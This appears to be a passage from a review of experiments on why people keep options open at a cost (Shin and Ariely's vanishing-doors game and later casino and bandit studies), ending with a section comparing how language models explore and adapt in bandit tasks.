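People also keep options open when payoffs don't change. In four experiments reported in *Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004), participants played a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. They had a limited number of clicks. A click inside a room earned a random amount of money, but a click on a door earned nothing. The doors always stayed open for some players, while for others a door shrank with every click made elsewhere and disappeared for good after 15 such clicks.

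In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each. All three rooms paid 3¢ per click on average, so the most profitable plan was to enter one room and stay. Players whose doors could disappear switched rooms 16.7 times on average and gave up 14% of the possible earnings, compared with 7.5 switches and 8% for the other players. Keeping all three doors open requires visiting both of the other rooms about every 15 clicks. Each tour uses three door clicks, or about 20 over the whole game, so the average player whose doors could disappear came fairly close to keeping them all open.

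Players had to explore at first because they didn't know the rooms were equally good. In the second experiment, Shin and Ariely gave one group a practice game and told another that all three rooms had the same average payoff. Both kinds of information reduced switching somewhat, but the threat of disappearance had about the same effect as before. Players under threat were also more likely to enter a room, click once and go straight back, which used three clicks to reveal one payoff.

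In the third experiment, some players also paid 3¢ for each switch. They switched slightly less than the others, but the threat still more than doubled switching overall, from 5.4 to 13.3 switches. Shin and Ariely describe the fee as doubling the cost of a switch, but they list average payoffs of 10¢ per click for this experiment, which would make the increase only 30%.

The last experiment was designed to separate the desire for flexibility from an aversion to loss. Some players could press a button to bring back a vanished door, either for free or for a known fee. When reactivation was free, a door's disappearance did not limit the player's later choices.

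| Condition | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| Doors never disappear | 6.1 |
| Doors disappear, free reactivation | 10.4 |
| Doors disappear, reactivation for 6¢ | 13.0 |
| Doors disappear, reactivation for 30¢ | 12.1 |
| Doors disappear permanently | 12.8 |

A player who only wanted to keep options open should have behaved the same way whether doors were permanent or could be reactivated for free. But the group with free reactivation switched significantly more than the group with permanent doors, and not significantly less than the group whose doors disappeared for good. Shin and Ariely conclude that people mainly dislike seeing an option disappear. The five groups had only 91 participants in total, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of reactivation.

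People do let options go when they can tell the options are worse. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, repeated the game with nine doors and 300 clicks. When all the rooms had the same average payoff, players whose doors could vanish typically still had four to six doors at the end. When the averages were 1, 3 and 5 points, they typically had one to three. Each condition had only eight players, and their strategies varied widely.

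Players with equally good rooms and vanishing doors still switched rooms about four times in their last ten clicks. With so few clicks left, they could gain little from keeping a door open, so the switching is hard to explain as a calculated hedge.

### What players expect to happen

In *Foraging for Alternatives*, Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) argue that whether an option is worth saving depends on how its payoffs change with use. If a fishing ground becomes depleted, the boat will need another. But if skills improve with practice, a person who switches between several may not become good at any of them.

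The study's 63 student participants each played in three casinos. Each casino had three slot machines in separate rooms, and participants had 100 clicks per casino. According to the instructions, a machine's average payoff would gradually fall during a visit in one casino, rise in another and stay the same in the third, and leaving the room would reset the machine. In half of the conditions, a room closed after 15 clicks without a visit.

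In reality, the payoff distributions stayed constant in all three casinos and differed between them only in scale, so any difference in behavior came from what the players expected.

In the casino with stable payoffs, the threat of closure raised the average number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9. The increase was much larger where players expected payoffs to fall, and smaller but still present where they expected payoffs to rise. Players thus adjusted their hedging to how they expected payoffs to change, which a fixed dislike of losing options would not explain.

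Their hedging lowered their scores. During the last 25 clicks in the casino with supposedly falling payoffs, players under threat averaged 56.2 points per click on a machine, compared with 58.6 in the stable casino. Neth and colleagues suggest that frequent switching gave these players too little experience of each machine to find the best one. The extra switches also used up clicks that could have earned points.

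In the casinos, the supposed changes depended on how long the player used a machine, so the casinos don't test hedging against change that happens independently of the player. Navarro and colleagues' first experiment comes closer to testing this, and players in it kept only modestly more options when change was faster.

### Loss aversion or a hedge with limited foresight

A person who can't calculate the value of every option might follow a simple rule, such as keeping each one available until it is clearly useless. This may work well outside the laboratory, where jobs, friendships and sources of food can get worse without warning and a lost alternative may be impossible to recover. In *Information versus reward in a changing world*, Navarro and Newell (2014) similarly argue that exploration habits suited to a changing world can look like mistakes in a task where nothing changes.

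Players with little foresight could keep refreshing doors near the end of a game because they don't work out how few clicks remain. They could also refresh doors when payoffs are constant because they don't trust the payoffs to stay that way. Neth and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the extra switching in the casino where payoffs were supposed to rise.

Limited planning explains the result less well when reactivation is free, because players don't need to plan far ahead to see that they can let a door disappear and bring it back later. Some players may not have understood or trusted the reactivation button, but an aversion to the disappearance itself is a simpler explanation.

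Both motives probably contribute. People dislike losing an option even when the loss has no consequences, and they work harder to prevent it when they expect to need the option. The experiments do not establish how much of this behavior is excessive. When the doors had constant and equal payoffs, the best plan was simple, and people clearly lost money by keeping doors open. For the games with drifting payoffs, we would need to compare people with a planner that accounts for vanishing options to tell a useful hedge from an excessive one.

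### Language models on changing bandits

Trained agents can adapt to change without an explicit rule for doing so. For example, Song and colleagues trained a network on recorded runs to predict which arms would be best in the future. Language models approach bandits similarly, reading the history of choices and rewards as text and then naming the next arm.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave six language models the four-armed task described above. Three were ordinary models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3), and three write out a chain of reasoning before they answer (o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1). They compared the models' choices with those of 31 people who had played the same task for 300 rounds in an earlier laboratory study.

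People had lower regret than the language models and several standard bandit algorithms. Language models without reasoning accumulated regret much faster than people did. Reasoning reduced regret considerably, bringing it close to the human level in some settings. In a simpler task with two unchanging arms and ten rounds, the reasoning models explored about as much as people did, but in the task with drifting arms they were less effective than people at seeking out uncertain arms.

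This weakness may be less harmful in this task because every mean is pulled toward 50, so an arm with a high payoff tends to get worse while the agent is using it. As in Chen's simulations, the agent can notice many changes without re-testing the other arms. The study compares agents with people and algorithms rather than with an optimal policy, so it doesn't show how much reward the best possible learner could have earned. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better.

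*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to imitate participants in psychological experiments, on a task with a single reversal. One of two options was better until trial 50, when its advantage ended. In some runs, Centaur settled on that option early and never switched, even though its training data had included a similar task with several reversals.

A model can predict people's choices well and still play differently from them. Suppose a person chooses the first option 55 times in a row and then the second option 45 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right about 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but it never switches when it plays by itself.

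Language models can become just as rigid when payoffs don't change. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), two arms labeled X and Y gave rewards equally often, and people split their choices almost evenly. With settings that allowed little randomness, Gemini 2.5 chose X in 61% of trials on average, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points between runs. The standard deviation would have been 49 points if every run had used only one arm, so most runs must have stayed almost entirely with one arm. This didn't reduce the model's rewards because the arms were equal, but if the neglected arm had improved, the model would probably have been slow to detect it in most runs.

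Language models trained on bandits may still explore too little when payoffs change. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on bandits with constant payoff probabilities, both by imitation of expert play and by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Models that learned by reinforcement to imitate UCB often earned more than UCB, partly because they explored less. They could drop an arm for good after a few poor results. That can work well while payoffs stay constant, but such an agent would miss any later improvement in the arm.

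Other models react strongly to the latest results. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) compared people and language models in repeated choices where one option occasionally gave an unusually large gain or loss. The models tended to choose the option that had just paid best, while people were more likely to change their choice after any surprise. In one task, people who had just chosen the other option switched to the risky one 31% of the time if it had just paid a rare 10, and 15% of the time if it had lost the usual 1. But people who had just chosen the risky option and received the 10 were also more likely to switch away from it, which none of the models did. The models responded to differences that were mostly chance, as a learner that uses only the most recent results would.

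Every option in these language-model experiments stayed available no matter how long the model ignored it, so the experiments test tracking and exploration but not keeping options open. Testing a language model on Shin and Ariely's shrinking doors, or on the restless bandit with vanishing options, would show whether it gives up reward to preserve an option, and whether it stops doing so when the option can no longer be useful.
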